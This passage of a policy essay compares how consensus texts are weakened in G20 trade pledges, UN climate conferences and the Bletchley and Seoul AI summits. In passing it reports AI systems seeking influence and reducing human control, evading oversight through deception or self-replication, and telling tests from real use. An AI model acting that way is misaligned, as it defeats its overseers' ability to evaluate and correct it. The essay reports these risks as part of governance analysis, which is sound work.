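The G20 resembles the AI summits more closely than the WTO does, because its communiqués also create no legal duties. Its members adopt them by consensus. At the first summit, in 2008, the leaders of the members, then 19 countries and the European Union, promised not to raise new barriers to trade and investment. The promise became a regular part of G20 texts, and successive texts show what happened to it after Donald Trump took office in January 2017.

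| Meeting | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finance ministers, Chengdu, July 2016 | "We will resist all forms of protectionism" |
| Leaders, Hangzhou, September 2016 | Opposition to protectionism "in all its forms"; no new protectionist measures, and removal of existing ones, until the end of 2018 |
| Finance ministers, Baden-Baden, March 2017 | "We are working to strengthen the contribution of trade to our economies" |
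| Leaders, Hamburg, July 2017 | "continue to fight protectionism including all unfair trade practices" |
| Leaders, Buenos Aires, December 2018 | No mention of protectionism; the trading system is "falling short of its objectives" |

In the G20's *Communiqué* (2016) from Chengdu, the pledge stands between a sentence on exchange rates and one on communicating economic policy clearly. The G20's *Communiqué* (2017) from Baden-Baden repeats both sentences almost word for word but omits the pledge, and places the new sentence on trade just after them. It would be hard to explain this as general tidying of the text, especially since finance ministers had made the pledge in all six communiqués from February 2015 to July 2016 that Quartz's *At the G20 summit, the US turned its back on free trade* (2017) compares.

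AJOT's *G-20 Said to Be Stuck on Trade Language After German Nod*, which relies on an anonymous source, reports that the United States asked negotiators to drop the words "multilateral" and "rule-based" and to add a reference to "fair" trade. Germany, the host, offered a compromise without the two words, but France, Britain, Italy, Brazil, Singapore and the European Commission rejected it. The sentence everyone finally accepted does not describe the trading system.

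Accounts differ on how hard the others fought. Fox Business' *Treasury's Mnuchin Fends Off Push to Reject Protectionism* cites a senior official as saying that most of them pressed Steven Mnuchin, the new US Treasury secretary, to keep the pledge. Toh (2017) reports that many chose not to challenge him, to give the new administration time to refine its views, and that they also gave up language on climate finance. Both accounts may be true if officials argued for the pledge but avoided a confrontation.

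In Fox Business' *Divisions on Trade Dominate G-20 Global Summit*, the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, explains the result by saying that Mnuchin seemed to have no mandate to negotiate new commitments, and that it was pointless to ask too much of a partner who "would then simply not agree to it". DW quotes him as saying that ministers were clearly against protectionism but had not been clear about what each of them meant by it. Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's central bank, spoke of "very broad support" for open markets but no consensus, according to the Bundesbank's *G20 finance ministers and central bank governors to meet in Baden-Baden*.

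This case has all the evidence needed to show dilution: a known objection, a matching change in the text and the objector's agreement to the result. The new sentence also fits the definition of an uncontroversial commitment, since a government could raise tariffs and still claim to be strengthening trade's contribution to its economy. However, some free-trade language survived in a separate document from the same meeting, according to Daily Sabah (2017).

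Four months later, at Hamburg, the leaders restored the pledge to fight protectionism, but they counted "all unfair trade practices" as part of it and recognised the role of "legitimate trade defence instruments", which include tariffs on goods sold below cost. Governments that opposed tariffs could cite this wording, but so could the Trump administration to justify new ones. The *G20 Leaders Declaration Evaluation* by the B20, the G20's official business group, found that the commitments fell short of those made at Hangzhou. The trade paragraphs do not repeat the promise to avoid new barriers and remove existing ones, although that promise still had almost 18 months to run.

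The G20's pledge against new protectionist measures was due to expire a month after the leaders met in Buenos Aires in 2018, and they did not extend it. Their declaration recognised the multilateral trading system's contribution, said the system was falling short and supported reform of the WTO. Social Watch's *Trade* reports that the United States accepted the praise in exchange for the other members accepting the criticism.

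Thomas Bernes, a Canadian trade expert, called the G20 communiqué's trade language "the weakest wording on trade that we've ever had" in Fortune's *G-20 Leaders Give Nod to Trump in Watered-Down Trade Language* (2018). But a Brazilian official considered it a victory for multilateralism, and Russia's chief negotiator thought that getting a communiqué was a success in itself. She had some reason to think so, because the G7 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum had both failed to produce a lasting joint statement that year. In Caixin Global's *G-20 Leaders Back Multilateral Trade, WTO Reform* (2018), a Chinese official interpreted the text as still opposed to protectionism.

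The text was weaker on protectionism, but it also called for WTO reform, which the United States wanted and the White House particularly praised. The *2018 G20 Buenos Aires Summit Final Compliance Report* (Cicci, Han and colleagues, 2019) treats this call as effectively the only concrete trade commitment and gives 14 of the 20 members, including the United States, full marks for keeping it. Members earned full marks by making concrete proposals, without having to agree on any. More than seven years after the summit, the ministers in Yaoundé still could not agree on a reform declaration.

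The other 19 members also had an alternative to diluting the pledge. In the same declaration, they reaffirmed the Paris climate agreement and let the United States state its disagreement in a separate paragraph. Diplomatic Courier's *G20 Slip on Trade Protectionism Calls for Agenda-Setting Reforms* points out that they made no similar statement against protectionism, and suggests that the developing countries among them lacked the influence to get one. Another possible reason is that a pledge not to raise tariffs is less useful to the others if the largest importer doesn't join. Bernes also referred to differences among the 19, so some of them may not have minded losing the pledge.

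Blocking, linkage, coercion and dilution all occur in trade. Dilution is the most likely of the four at an AI summit, where no state has a veto and a signature is worth little. But dilution is less necessary there than at the G20, whose communiqués are supposed to represent a fixed group of members. An AI summit host in Schäuble's position could keep the pledge and publish the declaration without the American signature.

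## Climate: weakened words, recorded dissent and agreements that still moved

Nearly 200 governments meet each year under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty. These meetings, known as COPs (Conferences of the Parties), usually end with a political text called the cover decision. Decisions require consensus, as at the WTO. Large states have used the consensus rule to weaken several texts, but chairs have sometimes overruled a small state's objection. In November 2026, the governments that wanted a stronger text rejected a weak one and ended up with no text.

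### A convention without voting rules

The COPs decide by consensus because governments never agreed on how to vote. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, they could not settle rule 42, the voting rule in the draft rules of procedure. They have applied the rest of the draft provisionally ever since, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* explains. According to Super's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?* (2026), Saudi Arabia and other oil producers have blocked the voting rule from the start.

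Governments also did not define consensus. Super points out that the conference president judges whether it exists, and that an objection usually stops a text only if it has political weight, though news reports often state that any one country can block a decision.

If consensus fails, the convention allows three-quarters of the governments present and voting to adopt an amendment to the treaty. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this clause to introduce voting on other decisions. Fifteen years later the proposal was still on the agenda, "held in abeyance", according to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations at the 2026 conference, complained that "you also need consensus to change consensus", as National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*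 reports. The amendment clause means this is not quite true in law, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so outvoting Saudi Arabia on the voting rule might have little effect.

### Copenhagen and Cancún: objections from small states

In Copenhagen in December 2009, about two dozen leaders negotiated a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the last disputes among themselves. The leaders recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. Rich countries promised poorer ones $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020.

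When the Danish hosts brought the accord to the full conference, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected. Some thought it was too weak, and several resented that a small group had written it in private. The conference did not adopt the accord and decided only to take note of it.

None of the six was a major emitter, and their objection did not change a word of the accord. It did prevent the accord from becoming a decision of the convention, so supporters could not use it to instruct the convention's bodies. They then invited governments to associate themselves with the accord by letter, and more than 110 did, so the outcome looks more like an agreement opened for signature than a diluted one.

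The accord was probably weakened more before the six objectors saw it than afterwards. Mark Lynas, a writer who sat in the leaders' meeting with the Maldives delegation, reported that China had insisted on removing a target for rich countries to cut their emissions by 80 percent by 2050. This is one participant's account, and his delegation wanted the target. If he is right, China influenced the text more in private than six smaller states could by objecting in public, since they could only change how the conference received it.

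A year later, in Cancún, governments turned most of the accord into formal decisions. Only Bolivia objected, saying the text would allow far too much warming. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who chaired the talks, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and declared the text adopted. Her ruling in effect let the other governments outvote Bolivia, without weakening the text.

Espinosa could do this because Bolivia had no allies in the room and the agreements would work without it. Overruling a larger state is riskier. When the Qatari chair of the 2012 conference in Doha ignored an objection from Russia, Russia, supported by Ukraine and Belarus, responded the following June by blocking the agenda of one of the convention's permanent bodies for two weeks. They wanted a discussion of how the convention makes decisions. The subject is still on the agenda, and governments again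 failed to agree on it in 2026, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

### Paris and Glasgow: one word for a large state

On the last day of the Paris conference, 12 December 2015, American lawyers objected to the word "shall" in the final draft of Article 4.4, which said developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by adopting emission targets for their whole economies. Barack Obama planned to join the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which he could do only if it placed no new legal duty on the United States to cut emissions. Officials from the convention's secretariat then changed "shall" to "should" in a list of technical corrections they read aloud. The French chair, Laurent Fabius, declared the agreement adopted soon afterwards, and Nicaragua complained that he had not let it speak first.

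The United States was the world's second-largest emitter. Other governments also remembered the Kyoto Protocol, which had gone ahead without the United States and covered a shrinking share of global emissions. The objection, the change to the text and the signature are all known, so it is hard to dispute that the text was weakened.

The loss was fairly small, though. Every developed country had already announced a target for its whole economy, so the original sentence had little depth in Downs and colleagues' sense, though a stronger version would still have bound later governments. The change did not secure lasting American membership. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

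At Glasgow in 2021, the successive drafts show the wording on coal weakening step by step.

| Version | What it asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| First draft, 10 November | "accelerate the phasing-out of coal and subsidies for fossil fuels" |
| Second draft, 12 November | Accelerate "the phaseout of unabated coal power and of inefficient subsidies" |
| Third draft, 13 November | Accelerate "efforts towards the phase-out of unabated coal power" |
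| Adopted text, 13 November | Accelerate "efforts towards the phasedown of unabated coal power" |

The word "unabated" exempted coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide, and "efforts towards" meant governments could comply without succeeding. India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, read out the last change in the closing session. Switzerland, the European Union and several island states protested but accepted it, and the British chair, Alok Sharma, apologised to delegates for how it had come about.

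India was the third-largest emitter and got about 70 percent of its electricity from coal. China, which burns about half of the world's coal, had already used the phrase "phase down" in a joint statement with the United States three days earlier. It would be a mistake to blame India alone for the result, especially since the drafters had added two of the three qualifications before Yadav spoke.

Changing "phase-out" to "phase-down" in Glasgow removed the end point, since a phase-out finishes at zero and any reduction counts as a phase-down. Even so, no earlier COP decision had mentioned coal. Two years later, in Dubai, governments called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", which also covers oil and gas. Goodfellow (2026) describes this sequence in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table* and argues that objectors get texts weakened before they reach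 the floor. The Glasgow drafts support that argument, but the Dubai text, which Saudi Arabia did not block, shows that later agreements can go further than a weakened one.

### Belém: the roadmap outside the decision

Countries at the next two conferences had to decide what to do with the Dubai wording. At Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries wanted the conference to agree on a plan to phase out fossil fuels, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The main decision, which the hosts named *Mutirão* ("collective work"), did not mention fossil fuels.

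C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, notes that the United States sent no delegation, for the first time since governments adopted the convention in 1992. It therefore could not have blocked the plan from the floor. Oil exporters and other reluctant governments were enough to keep the text weak, even without the most powerful likely objector.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that the Brazilian presidency promised to write two roadmaps itself, one on fossil fuels and one on deforestation, because governments could not agree to address either in the decision. Objecting governments cannot weaken a roadmap written by the presidency, though it also commits nobody. Colombia and the Netherlands arranged a conference of willing countries in Santa Marta the following April.

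The chair, André Corrêa do Lago, also overrode some complaints. Panama, Uruguay and others protested that he had gavelled through a decision on adaptation without letting them speak, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). After a break of more than an hour, he announced that the secretariat had confirmed the decision and that talks on the subject would continue in June.

### Antalya: the willing states say no

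Turkey held the presidency of the 2026 conference in Antalya, and Australia ran the negotiations. The two proposed a cover decision, the Antalya Pact, that recalled the Dubai agreement but did not name fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain, Panama and several island states rejected it on 22 November, two days after the conference was due to end. "We recognise that there is no consensus on this document," the conference president, Murat Kurum, told the closing session (McFarlane and Hobson, 2026, *COP31 climate talks break down as EU and others reject deal*). No COP had ended without an overall deal since Copenhagen.

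Accounts differ on who caused the collapse. *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, blames Russia and oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia for blocking any mention of fossil fuels. It counts more than 130 governments that refused a text that didn't mention them. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. Relying on unnamed sources, they say more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand.

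The two counts cannot both be right if they describe opposing camps, because at least 32 of the convention's 198 members would have to be in both. The most likely explanation is that the counts measure different things. A government could want the Dubai wording repeated and still oppose a reference to Brazil's roadmap, and some members of a regional group may not share its position.

The Saudi position is also in dispute. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports Bowen's statement that Saudi Arabia had insisted that "these words must be out". But according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the presidency claimed that the Saudis had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions and that the EU had then objected to passages on trade. Both accounts could be true if the Saudis accepted the wording in the draft, which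 referred to the Dubai agreement without using the words "fossil fuels".

On Underdal's reasoning, the more ambitious governments should have accepted the pact, since a weak text is usually better for them than none. But if the talks failed, the Dubai decision would still stand, and the pact might have been a step back from it. According to Goodfellow, governments in Dubai put the transition away from fossil fuels next to a paragraph on carbon capture, while the Antalya draft gave carbon capture a quantity and a deadline and no longer named the transition. The EU could therefore treat its veto as defending an existing commitment, much like the permanent members of the Security Council that could keep sanctions on Iraq in place.

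That reason existed at Belém too, where, according to Super, the dissatisfied countries accepted the text. They may have felt more urgency to refuse a second omission in a row than the first, but nobody outside the delegations can be sure. Kurum could hardly have overruled the objectors as Espinosa overruled Bolivia, because they included all 27 EU members and Britain.

Governments completed most of the conference's routine business. They agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News, although Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of the results as fairly limited or procedural. Around 80 countries also signed a separate pledge to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35 percent by 2035. The draft pact had the same target but did not require the electricity to come from renewable sources, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate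 deal in chaotic finale*. The willing countries could keep the target without the others' consent by signing it outside the talks.

Before the talks collapsed, Panama had asked for a route to simple majority voting. The Arab Group considers consensus the only way forward, according to Miljö & Utveckling. The European Commission now plans to propose reforms but has not yet put forward an alternative.

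### How the G20 treats an objector

The G20 has also dealt with objections on climate without weakening the text. In June 2017, a month before the Hamburg summit, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The leaders had already softened their pledge against protectionism to suit him, but on climate they put both positions in the declaration. They first "take note of the decision of the United States" to withdraw, and then "the Leaders of the other G20 members" state that the agreement "is irreversible" and reaffirm their strong commitment to it.

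This recorded dissent left the commitment of the other 19 intact, but the United States also obtained a sentence about helping other countries to "access and use fossil fuels more cleanly and efficiently", which several governments disliked. Putting dissent in a separate paragraph also cannot ensure that the other countries follow through. Soon after the summit, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that the American decision made Turkey less likely to ratify the agreement, and Turkey did not ratify it until 2021.

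The method suits climate better than tariffs, because a German promise to cut emissions is worth something even without an American one.

The United States went further in November 2025 and boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg. It had told South Africa, the host, that it opposed any document presented as a G20 consensus without its agreement. The others still adopted a declaration on the first day, in which they affirmed the seriousness of climate change and supported more renewable energy, positions Washington had resisted. Argentina's representative said his government could not endorse the text, but he did not block its adoption.

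Johannesburg was a refusal, because the declaration has no paragraph giving the position of the absent member, the United States. It also stretched the G20's consensus rule, because South Africa treated the agreement of nearly all members as enough even though the United States had objected in advance. At the WTO, a member that misses the meeting cannot block a decision, but the G20 has no such written rule.

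Trump did not invite South Africa to the next summit, which the United States is due to host in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the African Union will be the only African member there, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). His stated reasons were the treatment of white South Africans and the way South Africa had handed over the presidency, rather than the declaration. South Africa rejects his claims about the treatment of white South Africans. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are not on the guest list either.

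The American themes for the G20 year are deregulation, energy supply and "super intelligence". A host can avoid an argument about climate wording by leaving climate off the agenda. The members have discussed a first draft of the leaders' declaration, but it is uncertain whether they will all accept a final text. The finance ministers issued a statement, but China withheld its support from four paragraphs. The foreign ministers could not agree on a joint text in October, so the United States issued a chair's statement alone, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom.

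### Pledges that governments choose for themselves

The Paris Agreement is the strongest example of a text that everyone accepted and that still has substance. Its negotiators avoided arguing over a common level of effort by not setting one. Under pledge-and-review, each government must submit a climate plan every five years but chooses its own target. Each plan is supposed to be more ambitious than the last, and governments must report on their progress. Every five years, they also assess what they have achieved together. They agreed on the Dubai wording at the end of the first assessment.

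A government that misses its target breaks no legal duty, and the compliance committee cannot punish it. Saudi Arabia and Tuvalu could therefore join the same agreement and promise very different things. A target is uncontroversial if it merely describes existing policy, but it may add a good deal to that policy if the government adopts it because it has to announce something in front of its peers.

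The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much warming countries' climate plans would lead to. In 2015 it projected that the first round, carried out in full, would still mean 3 to 3.5 °C by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the 2026 figures: 2.8 °C under current policies, 2.6 °C if the latest plans are fully implemented, and about 2.1 °C if governments also meet their long-term net-zero targets.

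Projected warming based on governments' plans has fallen by 0.4 to 0.9 °C in eleven years. National Herald quotes Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, as crediting the agreement with helping to bring about a larger drop, from almost 5 °C to 2.6 °C. The higher figure resembles older projections of a world with no climate policy, while the lower one assumes that every government keeps its pledges, so part of the drop he cites depends on their doing so.

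The smaller fall does not measure the agreement's effect either. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts expected ten years ago, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Germany's subsidies and China's factories were making solar panels cheaper well before 2015, and would probably have continued to without a treaty. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Governments adopted some of those policies to meet their Paris plans, but others, such as the European Union's carbon market, predate the agreement.

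Any single figure for the Paris agreement's share of the improvement would be a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the conference had failed. It seems reasonable to give the agreement part of the credit, mainly because it gave governments a regular deadline for announcing targets that voters, courts and investors could then hold them to. China, India and many others announced net-zero targets around the second round of plans, in 2020 and 2021. Those targets account for the difference between 2.6 and 2.1 °C, and governments have yet to meet them.

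The review is weaker than the pledging. Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted new plans, although this is among the few things the agreement legally requires. If carried out in full, these plans would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining scenario, in which warming passes 1.5 °C and later returns to it, requires a cut of 45 percent, about three to four times as much. Emissions in 2025 were about as high as in 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes.

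The projection can also get worse. A year earlier, UNEP had put warming under full implementation at 2.3 to 2.5 °C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculation. That was a change in method, but American emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

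## Bletchley Park and Seoul: mild texts without a public objector

No government publicly objected to the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations, so one of the three pieces of evidence for dilution is missing. Other evidence is unusually good. The press obtained part of a Bletchley draft, one of the British negotiators answered MPs' questions a week after the summit, and a group of Western and allied governments issued texts with and without China.

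### What the Bletchley signatories recognised and what they promised

The Bletchley Declaration mostly describes AI. The signatories affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They list its uses in health, education and science, and acknowledge risks to privacy, fairness and human rights. They say frontier AI could cause harm through deliberate misuse or problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

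The promises are weaker. In four passages the signatories "resolve" to work together through existing forums, to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a research network, and to sustain a global dialogue and continue safety research. Most of the wording implies that governments are already doing these things. Supporting the research network could have required something new, but existing collaborations count towards it.

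The signatories also set an agenda for frontier risk. It calls for a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for policies that each country makes for itself, which may differ with "national circumstances". The signatories say developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them, but no government promises to require this.

Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the declaration but said this was to be expected from a first attempt and a compromise between rivals. A critic at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it a jumble of platitudes that did not go beyond existing UNESCO and OECD principles.

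That criticism applies more to the promises than to the passage on risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that the OECD's 2019 principles ask for AI to be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. A government could support all of that and still regard AI catastrophes as science fiction. In 2018, a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Five years later, the British government persuaded 27 other countries and the EU to endorse a text that included the word "catastrophic".

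The recognition was therefore controversial as an opinion, though still uncontroversial as a commitment.

### How the wording changed in the last two weeks

In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted from a draft dated 16 October 2023. British officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit. The quoted passages can be compared with the version the UK government published.

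| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How people should build and use AI | AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
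| The most powerful systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Measures for evaluating models | "clear" | "appropriate" |

All five changes make the text milder. Most are small, but the one on loss of control removes the idea that an AI system might try to gain influence for itself. The change from "must" to "should" resembles the American correction to the Paris Agreement, except that this text was never going to be binding.

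It is not known who asked for these changes. Milligan and Deutsch report only that the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier safety and an approach in line with the EU's own AI legislation. Neither request explains the softer adjectives. A government may have objected to the passage on control, or scientists may equally have advised the British that "seek" attributes intentions to software. The wording became weaker and everybody signed, which suggests dilution but does not prove it without a known objection. The drafters also kept "catastrophic", the word a reluctant government would have had most reason to remove.

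Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented the prime minister in the preparations, described the hardest subjects to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), but would not say which countries had taken which side. One subject was whether companies should release their models openly, so that anyone can inspect, use and modify them. Another was whether "safety" covers bias and economic harm as well as catastrophes. The third was what to do about the divide between the few countries that make powerful models and the many that only use them.

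The negotiators seem to have handled these disputes in different ways. The final text doesn't mention open models, but it does mention bias, fairness and the digital divide. Adding paragraphs on these subjects for the governments that cared about them made the declaration longer and broader without making any part of it more demanding.

### What China's signature cost

Clifford told the committee that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", just after mentioning the differences between China and Western countries. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, he said the organisers wanted one layer of agreement that was truly global, and had expected from the first day that it would be "thin". A second layer, among Western countries, would be thicker.

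This is good evidence that the host lowered its ambitions in advance to include China, which comparing drafts would not show. It is weaker evidence that China demanded anything. Clifford found that approaching Beijing was like "pushing on an open door". When his team visited the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, its staff talked about AI systems that copy themselves and about chemical and biological weapons, much as Western safety researchers do. Some Chinese academics at the summit backed a separate statement that called for far stricter measures than those in the declaration. Researchers do not speak for their government, but it would be rash to assume that Beijing removed the passage on loss of control.

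The host put its more demanding proposal, testing models before release, in the second layer. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement of a session with AI companies and the leaders of ten countries and the EU. Clifford said the companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.

One MP had seen reports that China refused to join this agreement. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had decided early on not to invite China to that session. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, and that the governments did not cooperate on security. He had an obvious interest in describing the summit as harmonious, but his answer fits the plan for two layers.

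If he is right, the willing governments gave up little by including China, since they could say elsewhere whatever China might not accept. But their statements elsewhere were also modest. The testing statement opens with the participants recognising "the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI". Clifford admitted that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

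He also told ChinaTalk that even the thin layer might have been impossible six months later. He thought American export controls had made China feel behind in AI, and that a more confident China would have had less reason to take part.

### Three texts in Seoul

Six months later, the South Korean and British hosts divided the results among three groups from the start.

| Text | Endorsers | Most specific promise |
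|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration, with an annex on safety science | 10 countries and the EU | A "shared ambition" to develop a network for safety research |
| Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | A plan to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own thresholds |

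The published counts differ less than they appear to. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) gives 28 for the ministers' text because it includes the EU. For Bletchley, the Lowy Institute counts 27 states plus the EU, and Ritchie and colleagues also count 27 countries. The official list has 28 countries, so both may have left out the host.

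Brazil, China and Ireland are on the Bletchley list but not the Seoul ministers' list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. Ireland was still represented through the EU. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) interprets China's absence as a limit to the consensus reached at Bletchley, but notes that Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the company commitments. A country can be absent from the list without having refused to sign, and few people would infer from Brazil's absence that it opposed AI safety.

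The leaders' group in Seoul had the same members as the Bletchley testing session: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Without China, these governments still did not produce a much stronger text than the Bletchley Declaration, which is rough evidence against the idea that the need for China's consent had kept the declaration mild. In the version reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create safety institutes and "strive to promote cooperation" among them. Their annex lists steps that "may include" sharing information about models.

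The ministers' text is more specific and has the support of 17 more countries. The ministers name two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without permission. The second is close to the idea that disappeared from the Bletchley draft, and India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia were among the countries that accepted it.

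A smaller and friendlier group therefore did not produce a stronger text. Downs and colleagues' argument about enforcement may explain why, since it applies even among allies. The leaders may also have wanted nothing stronger, as none had shown much desire to be bound by a summit.

The strongest wording in Seoul came from companies. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also lists promises to have testers attack the models to find weaknesses and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

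Splitting the texts made this possible because the companies did not need any government to approve their promises. They also did not have to agree on a threshold, since each would set its own, as governments set their own targets under the Paris Agreement.

### The thresholds that governments did not set

The ministers' plan came closer than anything else in the governments' texts to a promise that outsiders could check, because it had a subject, a product and a deadline. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, though a few workshops would have satisfied that wording. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* was less careful and announced that "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks".

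The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in 2024, but the Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan, which seems to have lapsed. No government is known to have objected to it. Britain and the United States had changed governments since Seoul, and France had chosen a much wider agenda, including tracks on work and culture. There was no permanent secretariat to carry the task over, so it would have survived only if the French had wanted it.

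A text can therefore lose its substance without anyone objecting to it. The Seoul ministers made a promise that was fairly specific by the standards of these summits, and it lapsed because their successors did not follow up on it.

Companies then set thresholds on their own. The EU took up part of this work through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

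### How far the companies kept their word

The companies' deadline was also the Paris summit. Shortly after the summit, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, published a "Seoul Commitment Tracker". In a press release reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group said that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. A company could fail this test by missing just one part.

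By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. IBM had summarised its existing practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These include all three Chinese signatories, so Zhipu has so far engaged less than its signature seemed to suggest it would.

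*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to do, using 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices across the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

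These scores don't measure compliance with Seoul, because the companies never promised to match the nuclear industry, and Stelling and colleagues rated written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does in practice. But some of their findings bear directly on the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which left them room to continue where they had said in Seoul that they would stop.

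Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies weakened later versions of their frameworks without clear justification. Outsiders would struggle to object, because seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit and few described an executive responsible for risk.

For comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on earlier pledges, made to the American government from July 2023 onwards. Six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, and each scored at least 66 percent. The other ten scored 60 percent or less and averaged about 41 percent. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher, perhaps because, as Downs and colleagues would suspect, they already intended to do more of what they were promising.

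### The scientific report and the safety institutes

The most durable result of Bletchley was a plan, separate from the declaration, for a panel of experts to write a regular report on the state of AI safety science. Britain had proposed it before the summit, and ministers from all the participating countries, including China, agreed to it on the second day. Clifford cautiously compared the report to the work of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Governments would nominate the experts, who would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

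The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report from the start. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, which more than 100 experts helped write, followed in February 2026. It found that AI capabilities were still improving quickly and that testing before release had become harder because some models could tell a test from real use. The United States reportedly declined to endorse this edition after backing the first. The experts published it anyway, much as the G20 went ahead in Johannesburg. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

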